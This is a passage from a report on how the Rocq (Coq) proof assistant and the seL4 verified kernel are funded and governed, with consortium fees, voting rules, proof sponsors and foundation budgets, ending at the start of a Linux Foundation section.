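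Inria could keep people for a long time. Hugo Herbelin was one of the first users in late 1987 and still sits on the team that governs Rocq. Coq's *CREDITS* file lists Bruno Barras at Inria from 1995 and Yves Bertot from 2000, neither with an end date. A focused research organisation with a five-year life can't offer careers that long. Other contributors in the same file stayed for two or three years, and someone else then had to maintain what they had written.

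The Rocq Consortium's *Sustaining the evolution of Coq while giving a voice to stakeholders* reports that funding in these years came "almost exclusively" from French academic institutions, above all Inria. With no customers to please, the developers kept their priorities close to what researchers found interesting. Version 8.5 brought useful changes, but users waited about three and a half years for it, to the end of 2015. According to the Rocq Prover's release notes, it was the result of five long-term projects, each by one to three named researchers. The projects included a new proof engine, background proof checking, and a more flexible treatment of universes (the levels that stop a type from containing itself).

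Public money can also be given for a specific purpose. *Pervasive Parallelism in Highly-Trustable Interactive Theorem Proving Systems* (2013) describes a 40-month grant from the French research agency ANR, starting in November 2011, for three groups around Paris. The grant paid for work that let people use Coq through an editor framework from the rival system Isabelle. The official Rocq projects of 2026 include an extension for the editor VS Code, but nothing for Isabelle's framework. Another feature, a language for writing proofs in a more mathematical style, still had a maintainer in 2011, but the team removed it in 2017. Research posts and grants reward people for adding things, so the upkeep problem in the example of the five engineers exists here too, even though no company is involved.

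Théo Zimmermann, a core developer, wrote in the abstract of a talk at LaBRI, a laboratory in Bordeaux, that the developers had only gradually recognised how much testing, documentation, compatibility and other ordinary engineering mattered. They began releasing on a schedule with version 8.6, which took ten months and fixed about 450 bugs. In its current roadmap, the Rocq Prover team promises to choose the best of several experiments that do the same job in the code, such as competing unification algorithms (which work out how to make two expressions match). A team with one product manager would probably have accumulated fewer of these overlapping experiments.

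The kernel is about the best case for public funding, because the maintenance that users need is work that researchers want to do anyway. Version 9.1, from September 2025, fixed three errors that made the logic inconsistent, according to the Rocq Prover's changelog. Gaëtan Gilbert of Inria fixed two of them and Yann Leray the third. Since 2018 the developers have kept a public file of critical bugs and the versions they affect, while Lean still had no security policy in the summer of 2026. Rocq's researchers are also proving that Rocq's own type theory is correct, which makes the kernel safer and is a good subject for a thesis.

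### What a consortium fee bought

By 2016 Coq had more users than its staff could support. In slides, the Coq Development Team (2018) cited a "shortage of manpower" and the need for a legal structure that could accept money and hire engineers as reasons for a consortium. Bertot and Maxime Dénès led the effort, with the Inria Foundation, a non-profit, as fiscal host. By March 2018 the consortium employed Dénès, and Vincent Laporte joined him as a second engineer that November.

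Users can give money in three ways: donations, membership, or a subscription to support services. Members and subscribers get a voice by "determining where some engineering resources are allocated", in the consortium's words. An undated price list from the Coq Consortium, which it marked as non-contractual, gives the fees for academic users:

| Intensive users | Fee for one year | Engineer hours |
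| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–7 | €1,000 per user | 4 per user |
| 8–12 | €8,000 | 32 |
| 13–14 | €9,000 | 36 |
| 15–20 | €10,000 | 40 |
| 21 or more | €12,500 | 50 |

Every level works out at €250 an hour, with 10% off for two years and 20% off for three. Members could use the hours for support or training. They also got priority for their bug reports, a private mailing list to the developers, and some of their code included in the tests that Coq had to pass. The six academic partners listed are Andrew Appel at Princeton, Adam Chlipala at MIT, Benjamin Pierce at the University of Pennsylvania, Zhong Shao at Yale, and Derek Dreyer and Viktor Vafeiadis at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

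If all six paid the top fee, the consortium would get €75,000 a year and owe its members 300 hours of work. Assuming a full-time engineer works 1,600 hours a year and costs €75,000 with employer's charges, the fees would pay for one engineer, who would spend less than a fifth of that time on members' requests and have 1,300 hours left for work that helps everyone. At these prices a membership was mostly a donation, with a small service that made it easier to justify to a university's accounts office. In their slides, the developers recommend the support contract as "easy to claim on research funding proposals", so much of the money was probably also public, but from other countries.

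On these assumptions, the fees could not have covered two engineers, so Inria, donors or companies presumably paid the rest. The price list has no rates for companies, but Inria also runs a consortium for the programming language Pharo, and that consortium's *Membership* page lists a top company fee of €9,503 in 2025. The fee buys ten days of support, consulting or specific development, and the company can spend all ten days on a feature it wants. At seven hours a day, that is about €136 an hour, a little over half what Coq charged academics.

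Neither the consortium's own page nor its price list identifies a feature that a member requested. Dénès and Laporte put a lot of work into Coq itself. According to the Rocq Prover's release notes, they and Benjamin Grégoire added primitive integers, which let a proof calculate with the processor's own whole numbers. Grégoire and Dénès had wanted to do this long before there was a consortium to pay for it. A Coq development plan from before version 8.4 already listed machine arithmetic and pointed to their experimental work. A member could still plausibly have requested the feature, since anyone proving things about cryptographic code would want it.

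The consortium seems to have become less important since then. The team used two slides of its 2018 presentation to ask for sponsors and partners, but Sozeau's 2024 slides don't mention the consortium. By then the Coq Platform, the standard bundle of Coq and tested packages, was late because of trouble building it on Windows and newer Macs. Inria, the public institute, was again paying for dull but necessary work. Its engineer Romain Tetley was helping the maintainer, Michael Soegtrop, and it had opened a three-year post that the team hoped to make permanent.

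### Twelve votes

Rocq Prover's *Rocq Governance* (version 1.0, June 2026) puts a core team in charge of Rocq and its official projects. The team chooses its own new members and elects a project leader every year. The leader, currently Matthieu Sozeau, represents the team and maintains the long-term roadmap. If nobody else stands, the leader stays on automatically.

Maintainers normally make decisions by discussion. If that fails, the leader can call an anonymous vote on a yes-or-no question, with two weeks' notice and 72 hours to vote. A proposal needs at least two thirds of the votes cast to pass. If neither side gets two thirds, the leader may call a second vote with the same notice, which needs only a simple majority, and the leader's vote breaks a tie.

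Suppose a consortium member pays for a faster version of a common proof command. A consortium engineer writes it, but it breaks thousands of old proofs. The maintainers disagree about whether to accept it, and the question goes to the core team, which has 12 members according to Rocq Prover's *Core Team* page.

| For | Against | Abstaining | First vote | Second vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
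| 8 | 4 | 0 | Passes | Not needed |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | No result | Passes |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | No result | The leader's side wins |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Passes | Not needed |

With seven in favour, the proposal takes at least 34 days to pass, and it passes only if the leader chooses to hold the second vote. A leader who was among the five opponents could decline to hold it. The member that paid for the work has no vote at any stage, and the core team can still reject the change.

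That separation is a little less strict in practice, because the engineers can have rights that the members lack. When the Coq project gave each component a team of maintainers in version 8.12, its *Recent changes* page listed 31 people who could review and accept changes. They included Dénès and Laporte, so an engineer working for the consortium could also judge other people's work on Coq. Neither man is on the core team in 2026.

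Inria has far more influence than the consortium. *Rocq 9.2.0* (Herbelin, Pédrot and colleagues, 2026) lists Sozeau, Bertot and Gilbert as Inria staff, and a fourth core member, Nicolas Tabareau, leads a team there. Two more work for other French public bodies, Pierre Roux at the aerospace laboratory ONERA and Zimmermann at the engineering school Télécom Paris. Jason Gross works at a company called Theorem, and Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias at the Lean FRO. The author list gives no employer for the remaining four. If they all work at Inria, as Herbelin did when he led a team there in 2013, the institute employs eight of the 12 core members, the two thirds that a first vote requires.

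That would be alarming if Inria were Amazon, but Inria doesn't sell anything whose safety depends on Rocq accepting a proof. Its researchers also have permanent posts and their own reputations, so it is hard to imagine the institute telling them how to vote on a proof command. The more likely bias, visible in the old versions of Coq, is towards work that makes a good paper.

### What companies paid for and built

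Companies that depend on Rocq have mostly influenced it outside the consortium. Nomadic Labs, for example, is a Paris company that develops the Tezos blockchain. Tezos runs on code written in the programming language OCaml, and the company wanted Coq to extract programs that use a particular kind of OCaml type. These types let the compiler rule out certain mistakes, such as an instruction to add two numbers when only one is available. The European Union's research database CORDIS describes a project called Coqaml, supervised by Tabareau at Inria, that would extract such programs and prove the extraction correct. The EU paid for it, and the researcher was to spend part of the time at Nomadic Labs.

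The company influenced the agenda here without paying for the feature, because it had a real problem for a researcher to work on and could offer that researcher a desk. By 2024 Sozeau was presenting a verified route from Coq to OCaml that he, Tabareau and Yannick Forster had built. However, the trade site The Blockchain reported that the Tezos Foundation was funding Inria research on cryptography, distributed systems and OCaml. Coq isn't on that list, but it is written in OCaml, so it may have benefited indirectly.

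BedRock Systems, later BlueRock Security, had little need for premium support because it built its own proofs and employed people with inside knowledge of Coq. BedRock's *Developing With Formal Methods* (2022) describes a commercial hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one machine, with a proof in Coq that its C++ and assembly code is correct. Gregory Malecha, one of the engineers behind it, had contributed to Coq since at least 2016. At a workshop where Coq developers answered questions in public, someone from BedRock could raise the company's experiments with them directly, according to *Notes from the CoqPL 2024 Q/A session*.

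There is no well-documented case of a company leaving the consortium, but BedRock gives some idea of what happens when a company's experts leave. By May 2026 Malecha and his colleague Jasper Haag were at another company, SkyLabs AI. *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification using Rocq* (Beringer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) still uses Rocq on the same kind of C++ code. Malecha also contributed to Rocq 9.2 that year, and Rodolphe Lepigre, another SkyLabs author, reviewed changes for it and helps maintain the system that builds Rocq. Rocq lost very little from the move, since the people kept contributing. If they had gone to a company that used Lean, Rocq would have lost a demanding user and some free engineering.

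Rocq has gained something similar from cryptography work at a university. At MIT, Gross worked on Fiat Cryptography, which generates arithmetic code for encryption together with proofs that the code is correct. Google's Chrome browser uses some of that code. Proofs this large expose slow parts of a proof assistant, and the release notes for three consecutive versions include thanks to Gross for tracking down performance problems. He now maintains a tool that reduces a failing proof to a small example for the developers. He also has one of the 12 votes, which he earned through his long record of useful work. Chlipala, who worked on the same project, was one of the consortium's partners, but Gross's contribution is easier to see in Rocq today.

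### Did money put Lean ahead?

Lean has overtaken Rocq in mathematics and among AI companies. The Simons Foundation, one of Lean's funders, wrote in June 2026 that no other proof assistant is as widely used or as scalable. The simplest explanation is that donors paid for a staff. The Lean FRO hired 11 people in its first year to work only on Lean, and had 19 by the end of 2025. Rocq's *Rocq Team* page lists 12 people in the core team and 10 who maintain the kernel and the elaborator, but many are in both groups, and most are researchers with students, papers and grants of their own.

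Money can also attract people who already know how to build a proof assistant. Joachim Breitner contributed to Coq in 2018, before joining the Lean FRO. Gallego Arias, who built much of the newer software connecting Coq to editors, now works there too, though he still reviews changes to Rocq. Inria could probably have matched these posts for a few years at a time, but it doesn't normally hire that way.

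Rocq, however, continued at about its old pace while Lean went much faster. Version 8.9 had 54 contributors and about 500 accepted changes over seven months in 2018. Version 9.2 had 43 contributors and 486 accepted changes over roughly six months to March 2026. These counts are crude, since a change can be one line or a thousand, but going by them, Rocq doesn't appear to have been badly short of money.

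The dates are a bigger problem for the view that money explains the outcome. In 2022, a year before the Lean FRO existed, Mathlib already had 25 maintainers and more submissions than they could handle. Microsoft was paying de Moura at the time, but Inria and the French universities had been paying several Coq developers for decades, so Coq should have won if salaries had decided the matter.

Lean had one library, Mathlib, that mathematicians wanted to join, while Coq's libraries grew up separately. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) reports that from 1993 authors could hand their work to the Coq developers, who took over all its maintenance. Authors then lost the right to change the official copy, so active projects stayed outside, and an author's own version could diverge from the official one. A public package archive replaced this system in the 2010s.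 It now holds thousands of packages and makes it easy to publish a library. But two packages can define the same mathematical object differently, and then a theorem about one doesn't apply to the other until somebody proves that they match. Rocq's developers have built tools for this, and their roadmap includes better transfer of proofs between definitions. Mathlib avoids most of the problem by making people agree on a definition first, though this means a long wait for review.

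Paying an engineer doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. Dénès, the consortium's first engineer, coordinated a plan to write a new standard library from scratch, without trying to keep it compatible with the old one. The plan is still in Coq's public files, but the old standard library remains one of Rocq's official projects in 2026. Hundreds of people would have to move their work to a new library, and an engineer can't make them. Mathlib's founders had an easier task because their first users had nothing to move.

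AI companies came later still. The Lean FRO's timeline dates Google DeepMind's collection of open conjectures in Lean to August 2025, and the launch of Axiom and the release of Harmonic's Aristotle to shortly after. Coq had tools for AI as well. Inria began a five-year programme on language models and code in 2024, and Gallego Arias and colleagues had written petanque, a program that lets an AI system search for Coq proofs. A company that wanted to solve famous mathematical problems would still choose Lean, because Mathlib already had the definitions needed to state many of them and many proofs to train on.

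The library therefore came first, followed roughly in order by mathematicians, donors and AI companies. Money does much more to explain why the gap between Lean and Coq widened than why it opened. Money did matter after 2023, when the Lean FRO could assign staff to Mathlib's slowdowns as soon as they became urgent, while the Coq Platform was late for lack of an engineer who understood Windows. With five more engineers in 2018, Coq would surely have been easier to install and faster to use, but it might still have had no library like Mathlib.

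Rocq's developers have given both kinds of explanation. In 2018, years before Lean had any large donors, they complained about a lack of staff. When a user at the 2024 workshop asked whether Coq could do better on a problem that Lean didn't have, Sozeau gave a technical answer. He doubted that universes were to blame, since Coq handles them separately from the rest of type checking. The roadmap includes plans for common core libraries alongside specialised ones such as Iris, a framework for proving things about programs that run in parallel, but no plan to copy Mathlib. Its intended audiences are software engineers, programming-language researchers and mathematicians, and it is much less obvious that Lean has won among the first two groups.

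Charitable money may even help close the gap. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Leaning and Rocq'ing* page describes a project by four Inria researchers, including Tabareau, to translate statements and proofs between Lean and Rocq with language models. Mathlib is less than a sixth as long as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so its size alone shouldn't rule out a full translation. Keeping the translation up to date would be harder, because Mathlib changes every day and someone at Rocq would have to decide which translated definitions should replace Rocq's own.

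## seL4: a verified operating-system kernel after its public funder withdrew

The verified operating-system kernel seL4 also began as the work of publicly paid researchers, in Australia. In 2021 its funder, the national science agency CSIRO, dissolved the team that had built it. Since then, defence and security agencies, companies and a small foundation have paid for its proofs, usually one at a time.

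### Ten thousand lines of code, a million lines of proof

An operating-system kernel controls every other program's access to memory, devices and the processor, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C in more than 500 functions (Lewis, 2024, *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*). Drivers, file systems and most of what people think of as an operating system run on top of it as ordinary programs. seL4 isolates these programs from one another so that, for example, a fault in a car's music player shouldn't be able to affect the brakes.

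The team wrote its proof in Isabelle, which, like Lean, uses the word `sorry` to mark gaps. It removed the last `sorry` on 29 July 2009 and published the code and proof exactly five years later. The central result is functional correctness, meaning the C code does precisely what a formal specification describes. The team also proved that seL4 enforces integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't read data without permission). An automatic tool compares the compiled program with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler at moderate optimisation levels.

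The proofs rest on assumptions, and the seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about those. One is that the processor behaves as it does in the team's model. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, acknowledges that the confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels. A program can sometimes work out what another program is doing by timing its own memory reads, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The proof also covers seL4 only when it runs on a single processor core, while nearly all modern chips have several.

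The proof is more than a million lines long, or about 100 lines for every line of code, and it has to change when the code does. The best example of this is mixed-criticality support (MCS), which gives each program a budget of processor time so that an unimportant program can't use up the time an important one needs. MCS added only about 15% to the code but was very hard to verify, and *seL4 verification* (McInerney, 2024) uses one of its loops to explain why.

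A program's budget comes in portions, and seL4 needs the first portion in the queue to be at least twice seL4's own worst-case running time. If that portion is too small, a loop merges it with the next ones until the result is big enough. For example, if the minimum is 20 microseconds and the portions are 5, 5 and 15, the loop merges the first two to get 10, adds the third to get 25, and stops. If the portions were 5, 5 and 5, it would reach 15 and have nothing left to merge. To prove that the loop always finishes, the team had to prove that no program's total budget ever falls below the minimum. This must hold across the whole system, so every function that can affect a budget, including old functions, needs a proof that it respects the new rule.

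Much of this work also has to be repeated for each type of processor. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022) point out in *seL4 verification roadmap* that even optimising the code means updating the proofs for every verified configuration. A company can therefore write a new seL4 feature fairly cheaply and still be years away from having it verified.

### How CSIRO left

The seL4 team did its original work at NICTA, a public research centre. In mid-2015 CSIRO absorbed NICTA into its digital arm, Data61. In April 2020 the Linux Foundation (2020) announced that it would host a new seL4 Foundation, which Data61 had set up. At the time, CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* described it as a neutral organisation for "funding and steering the future evolution of seL4". The seL4 Foundation's founding principles made Data61's team a "permanent premium member", exempt from the $100,000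 annual fee.

A year later, on 1 April 2021, Andronick (2021), who had led the team, told the seL4 mailing list that she was leaving with Gerwin Klein and Rafal Kolanski to start a formal verification company, which became Proofcraft. In May CSIRO dissolved the rest of the group. According to InnovationAus, managers told staff that seL4 no longer fitted the agency's strategy, which now centred on AI. The restructure cut about 70 positions at Data61 in all. Sadler reports in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that the chief executive, Larry Marshall, also said he didn't think anyone could feasibly turn the research into a company in Australia. Proofcraft, which is based in Sydney, has since supported itself with this work.

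The University of New South Wales (UNSW) gave the team six months of funding less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed the decision (iTnews, *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*). The team had moved to UNSW by late July and is still there. The team's leader, Gernot Heiser, also chairs the foundation. In iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, he called creating the foundation "a wise move in hindsight" that had ensured seL4 would survive without Data61.

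The foundation could not have paid the team, though. Its budget from April 2021, in minutes of the seL4 Foundation (2021), shows membership income of $16,380 for the financial year, which wouldn't have covered one engineer for three months. The salaries came from the university and from Proofcraft's customers. The foundation provided an organisation outside CSIRO that could look after the name and collect money. The code had been open source since 2014, so CSIRO couldn't take it away when it stopped funding the work.

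### Board seats and technical decisions

The foundation is no longer part of the Linux Foundation. Since November 2025 its legal home has been Switzerland, where it is a non-profit association called seL4 International, though it still uses the old name in public. Andronick, in *seL4 Foundation Update*, explains that few seL4 members had any other reason to join the Linux Foundation but had to pay its fees as well as seL4's. The Linux Foundation also kept 9% for administration. The membership agreement of seL4 International sets the new fees in Swiss francs:

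| Member | Old cost, both foundations | Fee now | In dollars, at June 2025 rates | Board seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premium | $120,000 | CHF 100,000 | $122,797 | One each |
| General, 5,000 or more staff | $50,000 | CHF 35,000 | $42,979 | One for all general members together |
| General, 500–4,999 | $35,000 | CHF 20,000 | $24,559 | Same |
| General, 100–499 | $20,000 | CHF 10,000 | $12,280 | Same |
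| General, 21–99 | $8,000 | CHF 4,000 | $4,912 | Same |
| General, up to 20 | $8,000 | CHF 2,500 | $3,070 | Same |
| Associate (approved non-profits, open source projects and government bodies) | Free | Free | Free | None |

(The old premium cost is for a company with 500 to 4,999 staff.) The move made membership much cheaper for small companies and slightly more expensive for premium members, who must also commit to two years.

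Andronick, Heiser and Klein, as founders of the technology, have a board seat each. The seL4 Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists two other directors: Qiyan Wang of the Chinese car maker NIO, the only representative of a premium member, and David Hardin of Collins Aerospace, for the general members. Under the seL4 Foundation's *Rules of Operations*, each director has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and a tie counts as a rejection. The founders' power therefore depends on how many companies buy premium membership:

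| Premium members | Votes on the board | If the three founders vote together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (now) | 5 | They can pass anything that needs a simple majority |
| 2 | 6 | They can block but not pass |
| 3 or 4 | 7 or 8 | Premium and general members together can outvote them |
| 5 | 9 | Premium members alone can outvote everyone else |

Five companies could thus buy a majority on the board for CHF 500,000 a year, a small sum by the standards of the car or defence industry. The board controls the budget, the brand and the foundation's contracts, but a separate technical steering committee, chaired by Klein, oversees the code and the proofs. Under the Linux Foundation, this committee consisted of people who had contributed to seL4 or had merge rights, and Andronick promised to keep the same structure after the move.

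Anyone who wants a large new feature starts with a public request for comments, so that others can object before somebody spends a year on it. Approval doesn't come with funding, and the seL4 Foundation keeps a list of deferred proposals that it has approved but nobody is working on. To get onto the roadmap, a feature needs a contributor who has committed to delivering it. The most important condition, set out in the foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap*, is that a feature can enter the main version only if somebody has verified it or if it doesn't affect the verified configurations. Even if a premium member persuaded the board to pay for a feature, that member could still have to wait for the proof.

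### Who may call it seL4

The open source licence lets anyone change seL4 and sell the result. If a device maker removed a permission check to save a few microseconds, the proof would no longer apply to its version, but the licence would still allow the maker to sell it. The foundation uses the trademark to address this, because the maker can't call its version seL4 without following the foundation's rules. In 2024 Lewis named LF Projects, LLC, a company under the Linux Foundation, as the trademark's registered owner.

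The board sets trademark policy and can create a conformance programme, including one for verification. The foundation also publishes official releases with statements of what the proofs cover. These statements matter because the seL4 name alone doesn't establish that a product is verified. In 2024 the proofs covered 18 of the 32 configurations that McInerney counted, so a company could honestly advertise seL4 and ship one of the other 14. The trademark also doesn't give the foundation control of the word "verified". Our device maker could rename its altered version and truthfully say that it started from verified code. A careful buyer would want to know the exact version and configuration, and could then rerun the public proofs in Isabelle.

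A trademark therefore makes it harder to mislead people who didn't pay for seL4, but it also gives power to whoever enforces it. The compliance committee, made up of Andronick, Heiser and Klein, proposes the licensing conditions and decides which companies appear on the foundation's list of endorsed service providers. Andronick and Klein run a company that sells seL4 services, so they help to decide which of its competitors get an endorsement. There is no sign that they have abused this power, and they probably understand the proofs better than anyone else, but adding an outside member would still be an easy improvement.

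### The proofs that found a sponsor

Kolanski and colleagues thank the sponsors of each proof in their slides, which makes seL4 unusually easy to study. Adding later announcements gives this picture:

| Proof | Sponsors | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm processors | NICTA, DARPA, the US Army, a US Air Force research office | Complete |
| 64-bit x86 processors | DARPA | Functional correctness proved by 2022 |
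| 64-bit RISC-V processors | HENSOLDT Cyber, the UNSW team, the Australian Research Council | Proved down to compiled code in 2021; confidentiality followed |
| 64-bit Arm processors | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Security proofs finished in 2026 |
| Mixed-criticality support | The seL4 Foundation, HENSOLDT Cyber, the US Department of Homeland Security, Xcalibyte, DARPA | Functional correctness proved on RISC-V in 2026; 64-bit Arm next |
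| Several cores sharing one copy of seL4 | None at present | On hold |

RISC-V is a processor design that anyone may use. In 2021 far fewer devices ran on it than on 64-bit Arm, which is in almost every smartphone. Yet seL4 had its full set of proofs for RISC-V years before it had them for 64-bit Arm. HENSOLDT Cyber, a German security company, had its own RISC-V processor to sell and wanted a verified operating-system kernel for it. Heiser told a reader in the comments under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) that the complete proofs existed for 32-bit Arm but not yet for 64-bit Arm, and that work on the newer processors was not fully funded.

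The NCSC became the sponsor of the proof for 64-bit Arm. When it announced in 2022 that it was joining the foundation, it said that many government systems had previously needed purpose-built hardware to keep their parts separate, and that seL4 could do this in software for less. An agency that doesn't sell products can still justify paying for a proof if it saves money on hardware, just as a company can if the proof helps it sell chips.

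The proof of mixed-criticality support was delayed, although the seL4 Foundation called it a priority for years and car makers needed it. The foundation paid to start the proof connecting the design to the C code. A donation from a member, Xcalibyte, then paid for Proofcraft to set up the theorems for about 500 C functions. The foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* ended with a request for more money to finish the proof. The money to finish came from a DARPA programme called PROVERS. Some of the delay was due to the difficulty of the proof, but Proofcraft could hardly plan several years of work when it had money for only the next piece.

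Multicore support is the widely wanted feature that still has no complete proof. In *Verifying seL4 towards Concurrency*, Sewell (2018) noted that nearly all modern hardware was multicore and announced that the team had begun the largest change to its proofs so far. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* now describes the project as "presently on hold" and in search of funding.

The existing proof treats each call to seL4 as a single uninterrupted step, which no longer holds with two cores. If both read a counter that stands at 5, add 1 and write back the result, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. Lewis, who had worked on this problem with the CSIRO team before he joined Proofcraft, proposes running a separate copy of seL4 on each core, in its own part of memory, so that the copies never touch the same data. The foundation expects this version to be verified by late 2028. It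 will let people use all their cores, but dividing memory in advance is less flexible than sharing it, and the fully shared version would still need its own proof. Money and technical difficulty are both obstacles. Lewis calls the problem "very hard", and it needs a new framework for reasoning about cores that interfere with each other. But the team published some of its early work on this ten years ago, and RISC-V went from nothing to a full proof in less time.

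### Why product makers get their proofs first

Kolanski and colleagues end their slides by saying that "convergence and funding drive the roadmap", where convergence means bringing the separate versions of the proof back together. Funding can lead to a less valuable proof being done first. Suppose a multicore proof costs $5 million and is worth $500,000 to each of 20 companies, while a proof for one new chip costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to its maker. The multicore proof would have a total net benefit of $5 million, compared with $2 million for the chip proof. But the chip maker would gain $2 million by paying for its proof, whereas any company that paid for the whole multicore proof itself would lose $4.5 million.

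A product maker also has a deadline, a particular processor in mind and a budget that can cover the work, so it can sign a clear contract to verify seL4 on that processor by a set date. It is much harder to contract for research into how to reason about several cores, which might take three years or eight. The same is true of work on timing channels. The Australian Research Council and the US Air Force have supported part of that work, but the seL4 Foundation describes the research needed for more general systems as unfunded.

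Membership fees are meant to fill this gap, but seL4's are too small. In November 2025 the foundation expected $250,250 in membership income for the year. At that rate, the hypothetical $5 million proof would use up all of its membership fees for about 20 years.

The fees go mainly towards upkeep, which sponsors of single proofs have little reason to fund. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Become a Member*, the fees pay for rerunning the proofs and tests whenever the code changes, for test hardware and for answering users' questions. Rerunning the proofs means that problems are noticed sooner than in the browser editor from the earlier example, which can deteriorate unnoticed for months. If a programmer changes seL4 without updating the proof, Isabelle reports an error that day. Somebody still has to be paid to repair the proof, and every new processor type that a sponsor adds makes future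 changes more expensive for everyone.

### Open results and thin finances

The strongest argument for the arrangement is that it worked. CSIRO's exit could easily have ended seL4 as a serious project, but the remaining specialists have since finished the 64-bit Arm proofs and the central proof for mixed-criticality support. Sponsors in several countries paid, so none of them could have stopped the work alone. The results are also open, so a rival of HENSOLDT Cyber can use the RISC-V proof for free, and a hospital or a charity can use the proof that the British government bought for itself. The NCSC also paid for the foundation's new website and documentation, which have little to do with any one product.

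The verdicts seem to have stayed neutral too. A sponsor can decide which processor gets a proof first, but it can't make Isabelle accept a wrong one. The difficulty lies in the code and configurations that nobody paid to verify. In the second half of 2026 the foundation released seL4 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover, some of them relevant to security. Anthropic had reported a number of these. This reflects well on the proofs, but it is a concern for anyone whose configuration lacked a sponsor. Anthropic's reports also suggest that an AI company can now usefully audit a project like this at short notice.

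The foundation's finances look much weaker than its technical record. The seL4 Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) include these figures:

| | 2025, first plan | 2025, revised | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership income | $359,450 | $250,250 | None at the Linux Foundation |
| Support contracts for code, tests and users | $240,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
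| Chief executive, coordinator and buffer | $138,600 | $138,600 | $144,000 |
| Annual conference | $140,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Total spending | $589,600 | $453,600 | $429,520 |

The 2026 column covers only the money left at the Linux Foundation, which the board plans to use up as it closes the old project. New fees go to the Swiss association, so the fall in spending on support may not be real, but the fall in membership income is. That income fell by $109,200, exactly what one premium fee and one $20,000 general fee leave after the Linux Foundation takes its 9%. Other combinations would give the same figure, but one or two companies can make that much difference in a foundation this small. In November 2025 the board still had a sixth member, Matthew Grosvenor, who is no longer listed. Under the seating rules, he must have represented a second premium member. If his company and NIO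 both paid in full that year, they supplied nearly three quarters of the membership income.

Notes under the budget table list conflicts of interest for Heiser, over infrastructure work contracted to UNSW, and for Andronick and Klein, over payments that may go to Proofcraft. In 2026 these items come to $75,000, about a sixth of the spending. Declaring the conflicts is proper, and few other people could do the work. But the three founders are a majority of the board and their employers are among the foundation's suppliers, so a member who thought Proofcraft charged too much would have to raise it with Proofcraft's chief executive.

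More demand would help with most of this, but it has been slow to come. According to a panel abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), companies won't invest in verification without a market, the market won't grow unless regulators require verification, and regulators won't require something so immature. Andronick has been trying to change this in Europe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, relies on technical standards that tell makers how to comply. The draft standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification, so a company with a complete proof would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. Andronick proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as accepted ways to reduce risk, and the standard's drafters have accepted all three.

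If the text survives, makers of ordinary products will have a reason to pay for proofs that only defence agencies and a few specialists buy today. Proofcraft, whose chief executive wrote the proposals, would gain as much as anyone. The proposals also fix a real fault in the standard, which would benefit buyers who have never heard of seL4, such as a hospital buying a connected device in 2028.

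## Linux Foundation money: OpenSSL, OpenSSF and the Agentic AI Foundation

The seL4 Foundation left the Linux Foundation because few of its members had any other reason to pay that organisation's fees. Large technology companies have many reasons to pay them, because the Linux Foundation hosts the Linux operating system, the AI library PyTorch and, since December 2025, several standards shared by rival AI companies. Usually, the paying members control a budget and the maintainers control the code.

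### Board seats by fee level

American tax law treats the Linux Foundation as a trade association, like a chamber of commerce, and not as a charity. It can therefore openly serve its members, most of which are companies. The Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) tie board seats to the level of membership, and the Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) gives the prices:

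| Member | Annual fee | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | $500,000 | One each, up to 20 |
| Gold | $100,000 | Three for all Gold members together |
| Silver | $5,000 to $20,000, depending on staff numbers | One for all Silver members together |
| Associate (non-profits and government bodies) | Free | None |

The board can also appoint up to five directors, one of whom must come from the Technical Advisory Board. Non-profits and governments can only be associates, so a public hospital with $500,000 could not buy a vote. When Google renewed its membership in February 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) described Google's place on the board as "a feature of its Platinum membership".

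Until 2016, individuals who paid $99 a year also elected two of the Linux Foundation's directors, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. The foundation removed this right from its bylaws without an official announcement, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* reported. Softpedia counted ten Platinum directors at the time, three Gold and one Silver, so the individuals' directors had two of the 16 votes. Those two directors couldn't outvote the companies, but they could raise objections in board meetings, and they didn't owe their seats to the other directors, as today's at-large directors do.

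The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecast revenue of $311.3 million for the year, with 43% from memberships and donations, 27% from services to projects, 19% from events, and 10% from training. Twenty Platinum members would together pay only $10 million, about 3% of the total. Much of the remaining revenue is tied to particular projects, and 64% of the foundation's spending goes to supporting projects.

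Companies often finance a project through a "directed fund", a smaller membership foundation inside the Linux Foundation. *The Ceph Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets one up for Ceph, a free storage system. Members of the fund must also belong to the Linux Foundation. The fund's governing board raises and spends money to support Ceph, while the agreement defines the software itself as a separate "technical project". The foundation bases its claim to be neutral on this separation, since a company can pay for a seat on the governing board but not for the right to approve code.

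### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

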